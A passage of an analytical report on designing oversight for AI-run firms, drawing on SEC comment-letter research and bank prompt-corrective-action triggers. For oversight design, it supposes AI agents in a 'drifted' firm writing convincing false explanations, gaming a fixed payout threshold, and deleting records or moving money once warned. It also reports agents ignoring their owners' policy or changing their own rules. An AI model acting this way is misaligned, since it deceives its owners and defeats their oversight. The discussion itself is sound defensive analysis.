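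Most comment-letter reviews are short. Deloitte's *Comment Letters per Review and Days to Complete a Review*, which covers 2019 to 2023, reports an average of 1.4 staff letters per review, and more than 90% of reviews ended after one or two. The average time from the first letter to the closing letter was 48 days, and about 77% of reviews finished within 60 days.

### What a letter costs a sound company

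When SEC staff send a comment letter, they have not concluded that the company did anything wrong. A sound company can usually settle the matter by explaining itself. Because the SEC eventually reviews every company, a letter also carries less stigma than it would if the SEC reviewed only those it suspected.

Share prices support this view. Ryans examined 8,483 exchanges about annual reports from 2006 to 2016. In the three days around an exchange's publication, the average abnormal return (the change in share price after allowing for the wider market) was almost exactly zero. Some companies' shares fell sharply, but investors evidently do not treat a letter as bad news in itself. Companies' reported earnings tended to become more credible after letters without signs of serious trouble. Ryans suggests that investors may take such a letter as implicit approval.

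Letters still cost money. The SEC conducted 4,380 reviews in 2012, and Ryans puts the Division's annual budget at $135 million, most of which goes on reviews. That is at most about $31,000 per review. Ryans presumes that companies together spend several times as much on replying as the SEC spends on asking. A letter can also raise a company's audit fees, since the auditor may see more risk in the accounts and check them more closely. These sums are small next to the cost of closing a company, but an overseer should include them in C, the cost of the response.

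The burden is also uneven. Cassell, Dreher and Myers (2013), in *Reviewing the SEC's Review Process*, found that companies were more likely to receive a letter if they had low profits, complex businesses, small audit firms or weak governance. These companies also received more comments and spent more resolving them. Questions about accounting were especially costly, largely because disputes over how to classify an item or estimate its market value took longer. The researchers estimated the cost of an exchange from the number of letters, which is a rough measure because some letters take much more work to answer than others.

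### How well letters pick out trouble

Some SEC comment letters uncover serious errors. Usvyatsky describes two recent cases, Century Aluminum and MineralRite, in which the SEC's comments led the company to restate its accounts. Cassell and colleagues found that letters were more likely to end in a restatement at smaller companies and at those audited by small firms.

Ryans tested whether the text of an exchange could predict problems that emerged after it closed. He trained a simple text classifier on exchanges from earlier years, labelled by the companies' later restatements, then applied it to the following year's exchanges. In the whole sample, 7.71% of companies announced a material restatement in the year after publication. Flagged companies were 2.29 percentage points more likely to do so, after allowing for other known predictors. At that rate, about nine in ten flagged companies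 would announce no material restatement. A second classifier was trained to predict write-downs, in which a company lowers the stated value of its assets. About 24% of companies announced one, and flagged companies were nearly 3 percentage points more likely to do so.

Download counts, a much simpler signal, did about as well. If an exchange was downloaded more than the median number of times in its first three days online, the probability of a restatement rose by 1.99 points and that of a write-down by 2.91. The number of letters in the exchange did not predict restatements and only weakly predicted write-downs, so an overseer who treats a third round of questions as a sign of drift would be relying on weak evidence. Extremely long exchanges may be different, since *Comment Letters* (2018) describes 27 listed companies whose reviews ran to at least ten letters, and in many cases the long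 reviews seemed to go together with other significant failures.

Every company in Ryans's sample had received a letter, so his figures cannot show whether recipients are riskier than other companies. He also warns that they cannot show whether the letters changed companies' reporting or merely revealed existing problems. The figures suggest, however, that much remains uncertain even after an exchange closes to the staff's satisfaction. The SEC likewise says that its review does not guarantee that a company's disclosures are complete and accurate.

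Questions can also move a problem elsewhere. Ryans cites a 2019 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, who found that after receiving letters, companies did less to flatter their earnings through accounting choices and more through real business decisions. For example, a company might postpone research spending to reach a profit target. Similarly, if the freight company's owners ask only about its cash balance, the agents might spend the cash on long leases, which would make the balance look normal without returning the owners' money.

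### Publishing the exchange

The SEC decided in 2004 to publish its comment letters, which let Duro, Heese and Ormazabal compare private reviews with public ones. They measured how strongly a share price reacts to an unexpected profit or loss (the earnings response coefficient), which indicates how far investors trust the reported figures. According to a summary by Audit Analytics, which supplied some of the data, the coefficient rose by 10% in the 360 days after a public review began and did not change after a private one. The effect was clearest when the comments were substantial and when the shareholders included institutions that monitor companies closely. Public reviews were also associated with longer explanations in filings and fewer restatements.

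Publication may not be the only cause, since the SEC also employed more reviewers after 2004 and companies were still adapting to the rest of Sarbanes-Oxley. But it could plausibly help, because some readers of a firm's published answer will know things that the overseer does not. If the freight company wrongly blames a customer for paying late, the customer can object.

Until a regulator's questions to a company are published, only insiders know about them. Jenkins (2026), in *Do Delayed Staff Comment Letter Releases Enhance Insider Trading Risks?*, cites findings by Dechow, Lawrence and Ryans (2016) that insiders sell more shares before the SEC releases a comment letter, especially at companies that many investors are betting against, and that share prices tend to fall some time after the release. The results were strongest for letters about when to count a sale as revenue. Jenkins wonders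 whether longer delays make such trading worse, which nobody has yet tested. The owner of an AI-run firm could likewise sell a stake before buyers learn that a regulator has asked about drift.

### Fewer staff and slower letters

Between February and August 2025, 27 of the review programme's 299 employees left or agreed to leave. A government shutdown that autumn then stopped the staff from reviewing filings. Dunshee (2026), in *Corp Fin's Disclosure Review Program*, reports that more than 1,000 registration statements, the documents companies file before selling securities, had accumulated by the time the government reopened in November. To clear them, the Division paused its annual-report reviews. It has since restarted those reviews and says it will meet the three-year requirement, but with fewer reviews than in previous years.

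A company that wants to sell shares will press the SEC for an answer, but no company complains that the SEC hasn't asked it a question. If an overseer of AI-run organisations runs short of staff, it may well postpone routine inquiries first because nobody is pressing for them, and drift could then go unnoticed for longer.

Publication has also slowed. Jenkins (2025), in *SEC Review*, reports that the average delay between the close of a review and publication grew from 28 days in April 2025 to 100 in August. By March 2026 it was about five months, a figure that PLI's *SEC Comment Letter Posting News* also gives. The SEC released no exchanges in October 2025, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Comment Letters Are Still Telling Even as Volume Falls* (2026). Usvyatsky counts only 14 in March and April 2026 combined.

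The backlog makes it hard to tell how much the questioning itself has declined. *Corp Fin Comment Trends* (Jenkins, 2026) reports 1,485 new exchanges about periodic reports in 2016, 545 in 2021, 1,074 in 2023 and 975 in 2024. The count for 2025 is 423, but it includes only exchanges the SEC had published by early March 2026. Deloitte suspects staff departures and busier capital markets contributed to the recent fall. Usvyatsky is more cautious, because outsiders cannot see how many reviews the staff conduct or how they decide which issues deserve a letter.

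The SEC did not record its reasons for some of those decisions. The Inspector General found that only one of the nine industry offices consistently recorded why it had chosen companies for extra reviews. Staff had recorded how they set the scope for only about 40% of the 43 annual-report reviews the auditors sampled. The internal guidance on the six legal factors had been in draft since 2017 and covered only one of them, market value.

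Do and Zhang (2017), in *Styles of regulators*, found that the personal styles of SEC staff members have "surprisingly large" effects on the contents of their letters, the cost of dealing with them and the quality of companies' later reports. Two firms with identical accounts may therefore get different questions. An overseer of AI-run organisations thus has reason to write down in advance which readings call for which questions, and to have a second person read a sample of the replies.

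### What to ask an AI-run organisation

The owners of the freight company have the authority to demand far more than the SEC usually sees. A general question such as "Why have the payouts fallen?" tends to produce a long explanation. The SEC asked JetBlue better questions, requesting numbers and the method behind a choice. The owners could ask how the agents calculated three months' costs in each quarter, which customers had paid more than 30 days late, and which agent decided to hold the money back.

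They should also ask for the decision log, a running record of what each agent read, what it did and when. The log can show whether the reason the firm gives now was recorded at the time. If the payments agent noted in March that fuel prices had raised the reserve, it did not invent that explanation in June to answer the owners' letter. But a language model generates these notes, and the reasons in them may not be the ones that determined the agent's actions. Entries that the surrounding software makes automatically, such as the time of a payment order or the file an agent opened, are better evidence. The owners should keep the log where the agents cannot edit it.

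The firm's explanation of a single transaction is easier to check than its explanation of a general policy. Suppose the firm says that an insurer demanded a deposit. The owners can ask for the insurer's letter, the agent's reply and the bank's record of the transfer, and see whether the dates and amounts agree. They can also telephone the insurer. Financial auditors do something similar when they write to a company's bank and have the answer sent directly to them, so that the company cannot alter it.

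An exchange between the SEC and the chipmaker Nvidia shows why it helps to check answers against other records, even when nobody alleges dishonesty. In July 2025 SEC staff asked why Nvidia had left a $4.5 billion inventory charge out of some of its profit figures. Nvidia replied on 31 July that new export rules had caused the charge and that the chips, designed for China, had minimal use elsewhere. In its next quarterly report, Nvidia disclosed about $650 million of revenue from selling such chips to a customer outside China during the quarter that ended four days before the reply. According to the National Law Review's article, the sale does not fundamentally undermine Nvidia's argument. Still, a reviewer with access to the order book could have asked about the sale at once.

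SEC staff mostly work from what companies have made public. They can also request internal documents and calculations, and may draw on whistleblower tips and inspections of audit firms, according to Riveron's *SEC Comment Letter Process Insights*. An AI-run organisation with few or no employees will have few whistleblowers, if any. An overseer could partly replace them by giving customers, suppliers and lenders a simple way to report odd conduct. Some of these may rely on AI agents, perhaps built on the same model as the firm's, so the overseer should prefer reports from a bank or tax authority that keeps its own records.

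### When a false answer is as good as a true one

For managers, writing a convincing false reply to the SEC takes effort and carries risk. They have to agree on a story, lawyers and auditors may read it, and those responsible could face prosecution. An AI agent can write a fluent, detailed reply in seconds, with little to deter it from including something untrue. It could also study thousands of published exchanges to learn which kinds of answer lead SEC staff to close a review. In Ryans's sample of letters, standard opening and closing language already made up about a fifth of the text. AI agents could tailor replies to each question that still contain no more information than this boilerplate.

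If the record of a decision has dropped out of an agent's context window, as Andon Labs suspected had happened with Mona's old orders, the agent may give a plausible reason instead of the real one without intending to deceive anyone. With Luna, the researchers could check the agent's answers about attendance only because they had its written policy to compare them with.

A reply is useful only if a sound firm is more likely than a drifted one to give a convincing answer. In the thousand-firm example, 8 drifted firms and 99 sound ones received flags. Suppose the overseer demands outside evidence from all 107 before auditing any of them, then audits only those whose answers are unconvincing. If 90% of the sound firms and 20% of the drifted ones can produce convincing evidence, about 91 firms avoid an audit, and the chance that any one of them has drifted falls from 7.5% to 1.8%, below the 2.5%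 at which an audit becomes worthwhile. Among the other 16 firms, the chance of drift rises to 39%.

Now suppose the overseer accepts written explanations without outside evidence, and agents in drifted firms explain themselves as well as those in sound ones, so that 90% of the firms in each group give convincing answers. The probability of drift then stays at 7.5% whatever a firm replies. An overseer who stops auditing the firms with convincing answers will miss 90% of the drifted ones.

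| Response to a flag | Total cost, excluding letters | Drifted firms left open |
|---|---|---|
| Audit every flagged firm | 2,549 | 2.8 |
| Ask for outside evidence, audit unconvincing firms | 2,354 | 4.2 |
| Ask for an explanation, audit unconvincing firms | 3,855 | 9.3 |
| Leave every firm alone | 4,000 | 10 |

Letters that demand outside evidence save 195 compared with auditing every flagged firm, so they are worth sending if each costs less than about 1.8, just under the price of an audit. Most of the benefit comes from sparing sound firms that an audit would have wrongly failed, though one or two more drifted firms stay open. Letters that ask only for an explanation make the overseer's results worse, nearly as bad as ignoring every flag, even if the letters cost nothing.

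With the other numbers unchanged, an overseer should skip the audit after a good answer only if fewer than about 29% of drifted firms could give such an answer. Nobody has measured that share for AI-run organisations. Until someone does, an overseer would be wise to use a firm's written explanation to decide what to audit, and to skip the audit only on the basis of evidence from outside the firm.

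### From the letter to the enhanced audit

A letter also warns the firm. Before the deadline, agents in a drifted firm could delete records, move money or resume the payouts for one quarter. An overseer should therefore copy the logs and obtain the bank statements before sending any questions. It also helps to write to some firms that no indicator has flagged, as the SEC does through its three-year cycle. A letter then reveals less about the overseer's suspicions, and the replies from unflagged firms show what ordinary answers look like.

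Before reading the reply, the overseer should decide what would lead to an enhanced audit. Good reasons include the firm missing a deadline without asking for more time, refusing to let the overseer contact a customer, or giving an account that conflicts with an outside record. Awkward writing is a poor reason, because it depends mainly on which model wrote the reply.

The audit can then vary in size, much as SEC reviews do. For the freight company, the smallest audit would trace only the retained cash, from customers' payments to the current balance. A larger one would cover all the accounts, and the largest would also examine the agents' instructions, their permissions and the messages between them. The auditor, not the firm, should choose which transactions to examine, and should get the records directly from the bank and the log. If the auditor uses an AI system to read the material,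 that system should run on a different model from the firm's agents, since two copies of one model may overlook the same things.

An enhanced audit can also test a claim about the future. If the freight company says that one large customer is 60 days behind, the owners can ask when the money will arrive and how much the firm will then pay out. They can watch the bank account through the next quarter, with an agreed date for ending the closer inspection if the customer pays and the owners receive their share.

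## Bank prompt corrective action and its fixed triggers

An overseer can order a thorough audit, read a bad report and still do nothing. Bank supervisors call this forbearance, the failure to take a step that the evidence or the rules call for. It often seems sensible at the time, because the firm might recover and closing it would certainly do harm. In 1991 the US Congress tried to limit forbearance through prompt corrective action, a scheme that sets in law the points at which regulators must act against a weakening bank. The scheme has since gone through one severe banking crisis, though its record is evidence about AI-run organisations only by analogy.

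### The savings-and-loan crisis

American savings and loan associations (thrifts) took deposits that customers could withdraw at short notice and lent the money to homebuyers for decades at fixed rates. When interest rates rose steeply around 1980, many thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned, and they became insolvent. Regulators let many of them stay open in the hope that they would grow out of their losses. Some made far riskier loans instead, and taxpayers eventually covered much of the losses. *Bank Regulation* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recounts that critics blamed the regulators for acting too late and too gently. GAO had found in 1991 that regulators did not always use their strongest powers against unsafe banks.

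Forbearance is expensive because an insolvent bank gambles with other people's money. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100 and has assets of 98. If the regulator closes it today, the deposit insurer pays 2. If the bank stays open, its managers may take a bet with an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 14. The bet loses 2 on average, but the owners should still want it. If it succeeds, the assets rise to 108 and the owners keep 8. If it fails, the owners lose nothing, because they had nothing left, and the insurer pays 16. The insurer's average loss is 8, four times the cost of closing the bank at once.

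Regulators have their own reasons to wait. Closing a bank brings immediate complaints from its owners, borrowers and local politicians, while the consequences of waiting come later and may fall to a successor.

### Five categories of capital

A bank's capital is its assets minus its debts, so it shows how much the bank can lose before its depositors' money is at risk. The purpose of the governing U.S. statute, *12 USC 1831o*, is to resolve banks' problems at the least possible long-term loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund, which repays insured depositors when a bank fails. The statute defines five capital categories and leaves regulators to set most of the ratios that separate them. The main ratios since 2015 are as follows.

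| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | below 8% | below 6% | below 4.5% | below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | below 6% | below 4% | below 3% | below 3% |
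| Critically undercapitalised | tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | |

The first three ratios compare capital with assets weighted by risk, so a business loan counts for more than a government bond. They differ in how strictly they define capital. The strictest definition is common equity, which is mostly shareholders' money. The leverage ratio compares Tier 1 capital with total assets, whatever their risk. In 2011 there was no common-equity ratio, and the Tier 1 thresholds were 6%, 4% and 3%, compared with 8%, 6% and 4% now.

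A bank drops to a lower capital category if it fails a single ratio. GAO gives the example of a fast-growing bank with 9% total capital and 6% Tier 1 capital that is undercapitalised because its leverage ratio is 3.5%.

No bank may pay a dividend, or a management fee to whoever controls it, if the payment would leave it undercapitalised. A bank that is already undercapitalised generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, and the regulator generally has 60 days to act on the plan. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee that the bank will follow the plan, with a liability of up to 5% of the bank's assets. Until the regulator accepts the plan, the bank generally may not buy other companies, open branches, enter new lines of business or let its total assets grow. These limits stop it from trying to grow out of its losses, as the thrifts did.

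If a bank is significantly undercapitalised, or fails to produce or follow an acceptable plan, the regulator must take at least one further measure from a list. It can make the bank sell new shares, merge, shrink, give up a risky activity, or dismiss directors and senior managers. The bank also needs the regulator's approval to pay its senior executives a bonus or raise their pay.

The regulator must appoint a receiver to wind up a bank, or a conservator to run it, within 90 days of the bank becoming critically undercapitalised. The regulator may try something else, but only if it records why that would work better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which manages the deposit insurance fund, agrees. That decision lapses after 90 days unless the regulator makes it again. A receiver must take over if the bank is still critically undercapitalised, on average, during the quarter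 that begins 270 days after it entered the category. The only exception is for a bank that meets strict conditions, including positive net worth, and that the heads of the regulator and the FDIC both certify as viable.

Under the U.S. Code, a regulator that finds, after a hearing, that a bank is in an unsafe condition may also treat the bank as one category lower. The regulator cannot use this power to move a bank into the lowest category, so it cannot use it to force a closure. If a failure costs the insurance fund a material sum, the agency's inspector general must report within six months on why the bank failed and how well the agency supervised it.

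### Rules or judgement

A fixed trigger helps a regulator who wants to act but faces pressure not to, because the regulator can point to the law. It also lets banks know in advance what will happen to them and ensures that regulators treat banks with the same ratios alike. SEC comment letters are neither very predictable nor very consistent, because their contents depend partly on which staff member writes them.

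The argument for discretion is that no list of ratios covers every way a bank can get into trouble. In GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), officials of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, defend procedures that let examiners fit their response to each bank. They argue that more specific criteria could leave examiners too little flexibility when a new kind of risk appears. GAO contrasts this view with a report from the Bank for International Settlements. According to the report, rules can overlook unusual business models, but they are valuable because they secure minimum standards and make supervisors' actions predictable.

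Rules and judgement can also work together, with judgement allowing early action and rules setting a deadline for it. Prompt corrective action works this way, since it does not stop a regulator from intervening while a bank's ratios are still good. Its success then depends on regulators using that freedom or on the deadline being early enough to help.

### What happened to 569 banks

The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the first serious test of prompt corrective action. GAO traced every bank that fell into one of the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010. On average, fewer than 10 banks were in those categories each quarter in 2006 and 2007, compared with about 132 each quarter from 2008 on.

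| Outcome by the end of September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks | 223 |
| Dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund | 46 |
| Open and out of trouble | 30 |
| Total | 569 |

Another 25 of the 295 failed banks never entered any of the three categories before failing. They tended to be larger, and their average loss to the fund was $443 million, against $246 million for the others. Some had enough capital but few assets they could sell quickly, or relied on depositors who could withdraw their money at short notice.

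All 270 banks that failed after entering the scheme cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of a bank's assets, only slightly below the 29.1% for the 25 banks that bypassed the scheme. After allowing for the banks' condition before failure, GAO found that losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower for banks that had gone through the scheme, a difference that could be due to chance.

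That comparison includes only banks that failed and leaves out any that the scheme saved. The 46 dissolved banks may be the scheme's best results, since many of them merged into other banks without government help. A bank that raised new capital early to stay clear of the thresholds would not appear among the 569. Even so, Congress wanted to prevent losses to the fund in the great majority of failures, and the scheme did not achieve that in this crisis.

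### Few false alarms, and too late

The capital triggers look excellent by the measures used for the thousand-firm example. Regulators rated about 8,600 banks in early 2006. The triggers caught 270 of the 295 that failed by September 2010, a detection rate of about 92%. They also flagged 299 of the roughly 8,300 banks that did not fail, a false-alarm rate of under 4%. Most of those 299 were in serious difficulty. Only about one in nineteen of all the flagged banks was open and out of trouble at the end of the period.

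These rates don't show how quickly banks failed. Nearly half of the banks that failed had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less. The 45 days for writing a capital plan and the 60 days for reviewing it could take up more than half of those six months. Of the 270 banks that failed, 108 also skipped the mildest rung, because they were already significantly or critically undercapitalised when regulators first acted under the scheme.

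Capital falls late because of how banks record losses. A borrower misses payments, then the bank sets money aside against the loan, and then its capital shrinks. Researchers at the regulatory agencies pointed this out in the 1990s. One of their studies found that most banks at significant risk of failure between 1984 and 1989 would not have counted as undercapitalised under the later rules.

A trigger with few false alarms can therefore be a bad trigger for a mild response. Under the cost-loss rule, an overseer should take a mild step even when the probability of trouble is low, so most of the firms subjected to it should turn out to be sound. If nearly every bank that has to write a recovery plan is already failing or close to it, regulators are asking for the plan too late. This problem did not appear in the thousand-firm example because we assumed there that dissolving a drifted firm always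 averts the whole loss. When a bank failed after entering the scheme, the fund had typically lost more than a quarter of the value of the bank's assets by the time the regulator closed it.

### The regulators' defence

The regulators told GAO that Congress had not designed the scheme for a collapse as steep as the one in 2008. The Federal Reserve added that troubled banks failed to recover mainly because they could not raise capital in a crisis. The FDIC thought the study period had heavily influenced the results. GAO replied that a banking crisis is exactly when such a scheme matters.

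They also argue that the triggers have benefits other than rescuing banks. The triggers serve as a backstop when a troubled bank contests a regulator's order and delays it. They help state regulators, who had closed few banks since the savings-and-loan crisis, to carry out a closure despite strong pressure to forbear. The 90-day limit gives the FDIC and possible buyers time to examine a failing bank's books, which FDIC officials say leads to higher bids. Banks also often hold more capital than the law requires to stay well above the thresholds.

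These benefits are real, and the last may be the largest, though GAO's figures do not measure it. But they mostly concern orderly closure and prudence before trouble starts, and do little for a bank that is already deteriorating. The scheme may even make recovery harder. Investors may refuse to put money into a bank if its closure would wipe out their investment, and one industry group complained that banks have to preserve their capital in a downturn, when they most need to use it.

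### Earlier signals and slow responses

GAO tested several signals that change before capital does. In early 2006, loans in arrears and repossessed property made up 0.72% of assets at banks that later failed and 0.52% at comparable healthy banks. By early 2008, before most of the failures, the figures were 4.54% and 1.25%. The banks that failed also held fewer assets they could sell quickly and concentrated more of their lending in commercial property, which made up 59% of their loans in early 2008, against 39% at the healthy banks.

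GAO then combined capital, earnings, bad loans, liquid assets and unstable funding in a statistical model. Using data from early 2008, the model estimated an average 20% chance of failure within a year for banks that later failed without triggering prompt corrective action, compared with 3% for healthy banks. GAO had the benefit of hindsight, unlike regulators at the time, but it took its indicators from studies published in the 1990s.

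Early signals produce more false alarms. A large rise in bad loans (one standard deviation) raised the chance of failure within a year from 2.8% to 7.8%, so more than nine in ten banks with such a rise would survive the year. The 7.8% figure is close to the 7.5% chance of drift at a flagged firm in the thousand-firm example, which justified an audit but fell far short of justifying dissolution. Early signals therefore suit mild responses, and capital may still be a sensible trigger for closure.

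The regulators noticed many of these signals. Of 252 banks that failed between 2008 and September 2010, 82.5% had been on an internal watch list within the two years before they failed, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. They were much slower to act. Half of the 60 banks GAO examined that failed between January 2008 and June 2009 had received no enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure. Among later failures, that share fell to about 22%. GAO studied only failed banks here, so its figures omit cases in which early action worked, but they show that regulators with full discretion often waited.

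In GAO's survey of regulators, researchers and industry representatives, 23 of 29 wanted to change the scheme. Their most popular proposals were to adjust the capital thresholds to each bank's risks, raise the thresholds, or add a trigger other than capital. Of the 28 who gave an opinion on a trigger based on loan quality, 26 thought it would help.

Earlier attempts at such triggers had achieved little. In the 1990s regulators tried to add a measure of concentrated lending to the capital rules, but could not find a reliable one. Section 39, a companion law to prompt corrective action, was supposed to set numerical standards for loan quality and earnings. In 1994 Congress let regulators decide how and when to use it, and GAO found in 2007 that they seldom did. Commenting on a draft of the 2011 report, the FDIC warned that triggers other than capital appeared to carry a greater risk of unintended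 consequences, but GAO saw no clear basis for this claim. The regulators considered such triggers but did not add them, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2023).

### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, and Signature Bank failed two days later. Their assets had grown by 198% and 134% between 2019 and 2021, while the median growth at 19 similar banks was 33%. Both relied heavily on deposits above the insurance limit, which customers tend to withdraw at the first sign of trouble. Silicon Valley Bank had also invested in long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. Most of those losses did not reduce its official capital ratios because it had not sold the bonds. Both banks still reported enough capital to count as well capitalised, so neither triggered prompt corrective action.

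Supervisors of Signature Bank and Silicon Valley Bank had seen problems as early as 2018. GAO reviewed 69 written concerns that the FDIC sent to Signature over about five years and found that nearly all clearly explained the possible consequences. Silicon Valley Bank had 17 open concerns at the end of 2019, three of them about liquidity and risk management problems that later contributed to its failure. Federal Reserve officials told GAO that the bank had three times as many concerns as the average bank in its supervision programme.

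Regulators did not have an enforcement action in place in time at either Silicon Valley Bank or Signature Bank. The Federal Reserve began an informal action against Silicon Valley Bank in the summer of 2022 but had not completed it when the bank failed. According to GAO, the FDIC started enforcement at Signature on 11 March 2023, the day before that bank failed. GAO first reported that the two failures might cost the insurance fund $22.5 billion, and later put the net loss at $3.2 billion.

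The way the Federal Reserve wrote its procedures may have caused part of the delay. The procedures list ten factors for deciding when to move from a written concern to enforcement, including how many concerns are open and how serious they are. But they don't specify how many open concerns should lead to enforcement or what counts as serious, so an examiner can apply the list carefully and still not know when enforcement is due.

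The FDIC tightened its guidance in August 2023. If a bank has not corrected a serious matter by the end of an examination cycle, examiners must consider enforcement action and justify in writing any decision not to take it. GAO calculated that this guidance would have required examiners to consider enforcement action against Signature as early as 2019, though not to take it.

Examiners may also be unable to get their own managers to act. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), a second report later that year, drew on interviews with 109 examiners at the three federal regulators. Examiners at two FDIC-supervised banks complained that managers changed their conclusions without consulting them or would not listen to dissenting views. GAO recommended that the FDIC rotate the managers responsible for large banks to keep them from becoming too close to the people they supervise, but the FDIC disagreed.

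GAO asked Congress to consider triggers based on signs such as interest-rate risk, concentrated assets and poor management. GAO recorded in its follow-up to *Bank Supervision* (2024) that Congress had not acted by February 2026, and that the Federal Reserve was still reviewing its escalation procedures in August. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 crisis, had already required the Federal Reserve to write rules for early intervention at large banking groups, based on more than capital levels. The Federal Reserve proposed the rules in 2012 but never finished them.

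### A rule that limits early action

Two of the three federal bank regulators have since moved in the opposite direction. A joint rule of the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, took effect on 2 November 2026. It mostly limits when regulators may act, whereas prompt corrective action requires them to act in specified circumstances.

The preamble to the rule, in the Federal Register (2026), describes three levels of response. An enforcement action for an "unsafe or unsound practice" now requires imprudent conduct that has materially harmed the bank's finances, or that is likely to harm them or cause a loss to the insurance fund if it continues. The next level down is a "matter requiring attention", which the bank's board must see and the bank must correct. Examiners can issue one if imprudent conduct could reasonably be expected to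 cause such harm under current or foreseeable conditions, or if the bank has broken a banking law. The agencies intend to issue one for a violation of law only if the violation is substantive, such as one that forms part of a pattern or harms customers more than minimally.

Examiners can raise anything weaker only as a "supervisory observation". The bank does not have to respond to it or show it to its board, and examiners cannot ask for an action plan or track whether the bank has made changes. They also cannot turn an observation into a matter requiring attention just because the bank has ignored it year after year. The bank or its circumstances must first change enough for the issue to meet the higher standard. Failure to correct a matter requiring attention is also not, in itself, an unsafe or unsound practice.

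The agencies did not attach numbers to "likely" or "material". Some commenters on the draft wanted a probability of at least 51%, or a fixed loss of capital, but the agencies thought numbers would give a false sense of precision. The rule still relies on examiners' judgement but raises the standard of evidence they must meet.

Supporters of the rule argue that examiners produce too many findings about paperwork and processes, and that bank staff spend more and more time answering them. One commenter objected that such findings let regulators make policy privately, one bank at a time, instead of through public rules. The rule also gives banks clearer grounds for an appeal. The agencies complain that examiners have often kept a finding open long after the bank fixed the problem, which inflates the number of open findings and distracts directors. The OCC expects banks to save more than $100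 million a year, because they will have fewer findings to correct and less need for consultants, who can charge up to $1,200 an hour.

GAO also acknowledged these harms of false alarms when it called for earlier triggers. Another harm is that a long list of minor findings can make the major ones harder to notice. Silicon Valley Bank's case gives this argument some support, since only three of its 17 open concerns were about the weaknesses that GAO singled out.

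Opponents reply that examiners who can act only when serious harm is likely will often be too late to prevent it. Such a standard is also poorly suited to risks that are improbable but ruinous. The cost-loss rule supports them on mild measures, which can be worth taking even when harm is unlikely. The agencies answer that issuing a matter requiring attention requires a lower probability of harm than taking an enforcement action. They say examiners could have issued one to Silicon Valley Bank during 2022, because a sharp rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable. That may be so, but examiners had already warned the bank about liquidity and risk management. They lacked a point at which they had to go further, and the new rule does not supply one.

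### Whether weak procedures predict losses

The sharpest disagreement is over weak policies and procedures. Opponents of the rule regard the lack of a proper method for approving loans as a leading indicator because they expect bad loans to follow. The agencies reject this, saying in the Federal Register that commenters asserted the link without demonstrating it and that it does not match the agencies' supervisory experience. The agencies give no figures to support their reply either.

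GAO's findings do not settle the matter. The early signals it tested in 2011 (bad loans, few liquid assets, concentrated lending) are all financial, and examiners can still act on them if the risk is serious enough. Its case studies give the opponents some support, because weak risk management contributed to both failures in 2023. But a study of failed banks cannot show how many sound banks have equally weak procedures. To find out, someone would have to take all the banks with a given weakness in one year and compare how often they later got into difficulty with how often other banks did.

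The OCC concedes that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of risks and, in extreme cases, contribute to a bank's failure. It considers this unlikely because examiners will concentrate on the most serious dangers. The rule is too new for anyone to know whether the OCC is right. Examiners may also no longer track what banks do about observations, so the agencies will have less evidence on whether ignoring them leads to losses.

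Weak procedures may be a larger part of the evidence at an AI-run organisation than at a bank. At Andon Market, Luna's failure to enforce its attendance policy was a procedural fault that would not obviously show up in the accounts. An overseer who waited for a material financial loss would also miss a profitable organisation that had stopped following its owners' instructions.

### Fixed triggers for drift

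The owners of the freight company could adopt a small version of prompt corrective action by agreeing in advance that an enhanced audit begins if the firm pays out less than 60% of the expected amount for two quarters and does not provide outside evidence of the reason within 45 days. No owner would have to propose the audit, and none could prevent it by failing to reply to an email. Delaying it would require two owners to sign a note explaining why, and the note would expire after 90 days. Prompt corrective action limits forbearance in the same way, and the method is easy to copy.

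Choosing the measure is harder. Like a fall in a bank's capital, a missing payout may be a late sign, appearing only after the agents have been departing from their instructions for some time. Earlier signs might include an agent changing its own rules, opening a new bank account, or missing a report. Skyfall AI's agent changed its own rules for a good reason, so such signs will often be false alarms. The owners could still let any of them automatically trigger a letter of questions, and reserve stronger steps for missing payouts and audit results. After a few years they should count how many letters led to a harmless explanation. If hardly any did, the trigger is probably too strict and the letters are going out too late.

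Banks that hold extra capital to avoid the thresholds make themselves safer, because capital is what regulators want them to have. A payout, by contrast, is only a sign that the firm is following its instructions. AI agents that can read the 60% rule might pay out 61% and keep the rest, which would avoid the trigger without ending the drift. The owners could keep some triggers secret, as the SEC does with some of its criteria, but they would lose the benefit of telling the firm in advance what to expect.

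Regulators set capital ratios using common accounting rules and a long history of bank failures. Nobody has anything comparable for drift, so the first thresholds will be guesses. A wrong guess does little damage if it triggers an unnecessary letter or audit, but a lot if it closes a sound firm. An overseer could therefore make steps such as letters and audits automatic from the start and leave dissolution to judgement. It could also require written reasons and a second signature whenever someone decides to wait.

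## Temporary pauses and what they cost

A temporary pause falls between an enhanced audit and dissolution in severity. It suspends some or all of an organisation's activity while the overseer gathers evidence. In the thousand-firm example, a pause causes a loss of 10, a tenth of the loss from a dissolution. With the other numbers unchanged, a pause would be worthwhile only if it caused a loss below about 28.

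Much of the cost depends on how long the pause lasts. If the freight company stops trading, it loses the profit on every load it turns away, but it may lose more from customers who switch permanently to another haulier. Suppose that 3% of the remaining customers leave for good in each week of a full pause, and that losing all of them would be as bad as dissolution. The pause costs 10 after about three and a half weeks and 28 after just under eleven. If the owners only forbid new contracts, and this drives away 0.5% of customers a week, the cost takes 21 weeks to reach 10. These rates are invented, and an overseer would need to estimate them for each firm before choosing a pause.

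### What a pause consists of

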